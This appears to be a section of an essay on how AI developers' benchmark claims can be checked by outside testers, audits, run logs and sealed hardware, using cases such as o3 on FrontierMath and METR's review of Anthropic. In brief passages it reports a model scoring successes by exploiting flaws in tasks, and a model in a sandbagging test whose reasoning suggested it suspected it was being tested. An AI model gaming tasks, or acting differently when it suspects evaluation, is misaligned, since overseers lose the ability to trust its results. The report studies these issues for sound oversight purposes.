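Submission limits also work only if the tester knows who is submitting. In 2015 the organisers of ImageNet, an image recognition contest, announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months. The limit was two a week, which would have allowed about 50. The organisers could catch this because every submission went through their server. Nobody would have noticed if Baidu had run a public test 200 times on its own machines.

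### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

When an outsider runs every model in the same setup and publishes all the scores, developers can't compare their best configuration with a rival's ordinary one or report only a lucky run. The best-known example of such a test contradicting a headline score involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI compiled.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, when no other model had scored more than 2%. It released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested the released model within days and got about 10%.

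| | OpenAI's announcement | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Just over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | A version from before release | The version customers could use |
| Problems | Probably an earlier set of 180 | A later set of 290 |
| Setup | OpenAI's own, with a very large computing budget | Epoch's own, probably with a smaller budget |

The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The difference in problems probably can't explain it either. o3 solved about 29 of the 290 problems (10%), and even if all 29 had been in the earlier set of 180, it would have scored only 16% on that set.

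Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use, so its benchmark scores might differ from those in December. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on a different benchmark, confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and used less computing power. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a better harness or let the model work for longer.

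OpenAI had disclosed some of this. At the December launch, its research chief Mark Chen attributed the 25% to aggressive computing settings, and the chart included a lower score close to what Epoch later found. So the headline figure was probably a real result, but for a model and computing budget that customers never got. Epoch found the gap four months later, once outsiders could use the model, but couldn't tell from its test how much came from the model, the harness or the budget. OpenAI's run log could have shown this if it included the released version under the December settings.

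OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, so Epoch was not entirely independent of it. Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems as a check. It disclosed the funding only after the o3 announcement and admitted that it should have been more open. Epoch did publish a score that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that the money didn't influence the test, but readers should have known about the funding when they first saw the 25% figure.

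Outside testers can also get the setup wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK government test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens could have compared models fairly under that limit but would have underestimated the danger.

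Outside evaluators also make judgements about scoring. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it initially estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about six hours. METR published both figures, so readers can see how much this decision changes the estimate.

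### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark without the developer's help, but they need access to internal data to learn what the developer knew and left out. METR had such access when it reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its review of the company's August 2026 risk report is the clearest example so far of an outsider comparing a public statement with the private evidence behind it.

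One section of that report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models could improve faster than people can test and control them. Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

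The public wording may have been an accurate summary of Anthropic's best guess. But a reader of the private version would have learned that the estimate was very close to two and that the company wasn't sure whether the true figure was above or below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

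METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

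In the main benchmark analysis, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR reported this range, which a developer with a preferred answer could have left out. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Such redactions can serve both the legitimate safety goal of slowing a race between AI companies and the commercial goal of protecting trade secrets, so readers can't tell from the stated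 reason which goal mattered more.

The terms of access did protect readers by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of an ordinary launch table don't learn that something is missing.

Access also doesn't ensure that a reviewer will look for selective reporting. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR noted that it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had supplied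 both redacted and unredacted drafts, which let METR see what was withheld from the public. But METR acknowledged afterwards that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

### What the White House Accord requires

Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a broader commitment to outside scrutiny, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. SpaceX signed through Elon Musk's AI business. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the six companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before their 31 January 2027 deadline for having minimum standards for internal controls.

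Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the Accord's four layers. The companies will monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour in areas such as hacking and biological threats, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether these controls are "operating as intended", and a committee of the board will receive the reports.

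None of the four layers mentions published test scores or runs that a company leaves out of its reports. A company could satisfy the auditor that its monitoring works and still publish only its best score from 12 configurations. The January standards could close part of this gap if they required a log of dangerous-capability tests. Even then, the Accord probably wouldn't cover a table of coding scores like Norwell's, because it focuses on catastrophic threats.

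The commitments are also voluntary, with no deadline for auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could assess controls that it helped design, or agree to a narrow scope that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gaps are real. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another commentary from inside the industry, argues that a credible audit market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

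### Proving that a test took place

Readers might rely less on an auditor's word if a developer could prove its scores by technical means. Some processors have a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and can sign a statement identifying the program that ran inside it. Norwell could publish hashes of its model, its harness and the test. The processor would run the test and sign a statement that this model, in this harness, scored 68%. Readers could verify the statement without seeing the model.

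A zero-knowledge proof does something similar with mathematics. It lets a reader verify the result of a calculation on a fixed model without seeing the model. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so it is impractical for a large model working through long tasks. The evidence for both methods comes mostly from research prototypes.

These proofs would prevent Norwell from inventing a score or quietly testing a different model, as long as customers could also verify that they were getting the model that was tested. Norwell could still report selectively by producing 12 valid proofs and publishing only the one with the best score.

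Sealed hardware could count attempts if the tester also kept the questions secret. The tester would encrypt the questions and give the key only to the sealed processor, which would count each run of the test and include the number in its signed statement. Readers who saw a score marked "run 12" would know that there had been 11 earlier runs. This fails for a public benchmark, because Norwell could make its earlier attempts on an ordinary machine and use the sealed one once. Coding agents also use tools and websites outside the sealed area, and the signed statement wouldn't cover what those did.

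### Choosing the outsider

Developers can use outside testing selectively even when every tester is honest. Suppose Norwell gives its model to three testers whose setups vary as much as Norwell's own configurations did, and each makes one run. The highest of the three scores would be about 3.1 points above the average. Norwell could publish that score as an "independent evaluation" and keep the other two confidential. To prevent this, Norwell would have to announce each test when commissioning it or give every tester the right to publish.

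The developer usually decides which model the testers get and for how long. Testing before release can still affect the decision to release, but the o3 case shows that the model may change afterwards. Short access tends to produce low scores on dangerous abilities, since testers need time to find a good setup. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks for the acceleration study. A test done in the last few days before a launch would need a much more cautious conclusion.

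Companies also choose whether to allow outside inspection. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, as well as tests of the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. It lists no comparable reviews of Google or Meta. Readers therefore learn most about the faults of the companies that allow inspection, and could wrongly conclude that the others have fewer.

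Governments could solve part of this by choosing what to test and publishing the results, but the US government has recently disclosed less. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not release a model evaluation framework that it had reviewed with the companies. According to Tech Policy Press, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. Unpublished government tests may still influence whether a company releases a model, but they don't help readers judge the company's published claims.

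OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, published in May 2026, deals mostly with how to run and describe a test. It asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's full ability, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different harness. It also asks them to report the model version, tools, budget, number of attempts or retries, and how they checked for leaked answers and broken tasks. For comparisons, it recommends a shared harness or a fixed set "chosen up front", which would limit configuration shopping. If these details had been published with o3's 25% score in December 2024, readers could have seen that the score depended on an unusual setup.

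OpenAI doesn't recommend a log of all runs or a list of the evaluations it has commissioned, and it says little about who picks and pays the evaluator or who can block publication. It could therefore choose the evaluation whose result it liked best, even if the evaluator followed its guidance in full. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, state what they excluded, and be free to report unfavourable findings. Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards also cover how testers were chosen and paid, a topic on which existing reports scored very poorly.

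OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline of its models in Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable for tests of dangerous abilities, since many users will have Codex and a weaker harness would understate the risk. OpenAI also suggests that Codex could serve as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models, which is less convincing. Liu and colleagues found that harnesses can suit some models better than others, so a harness built by one competitor shouldn't be the only one in the comparison. Also running the comparison in each rival's own harness would show whether the choice of harness affected the results.

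The guidance supports giving testers more than scores. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research read records of its models' reasoning. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered almost every question correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in a control condition. Somebody who saw only the scores would have trusted the result too much.

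### Cost, secrecy and security

Outside scrutiny takes skilled people. METR's acceleration study required about 27 person-weeks of work on one question at one company. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but donors seem willing to fund some of this work, as METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Repeating every launch benchmark would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. An outsider could instead rerun a random sample of the scores, and the developer wouldn't know in advance which ones would be checked. Keeping a log takes little work by comparison, because the harness already has the information.

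Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing a log than to keeping one. A full log could reveal unreleased models and how fast each was improving, which is the kind of information Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors. But a count of configurations and the range of their scores would be little use to a rival. Developers can give the full log to an auditor and publish only this summary, as long as the auditor is free to say when the summary is misleading.

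Giving outsiders access also creates more places from which sensitive information can leak. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers have good reason to be careful with biological test material or a copy of the model, but an auditor doesn't need either to find out how many times Norwell ran a coding benchmark.
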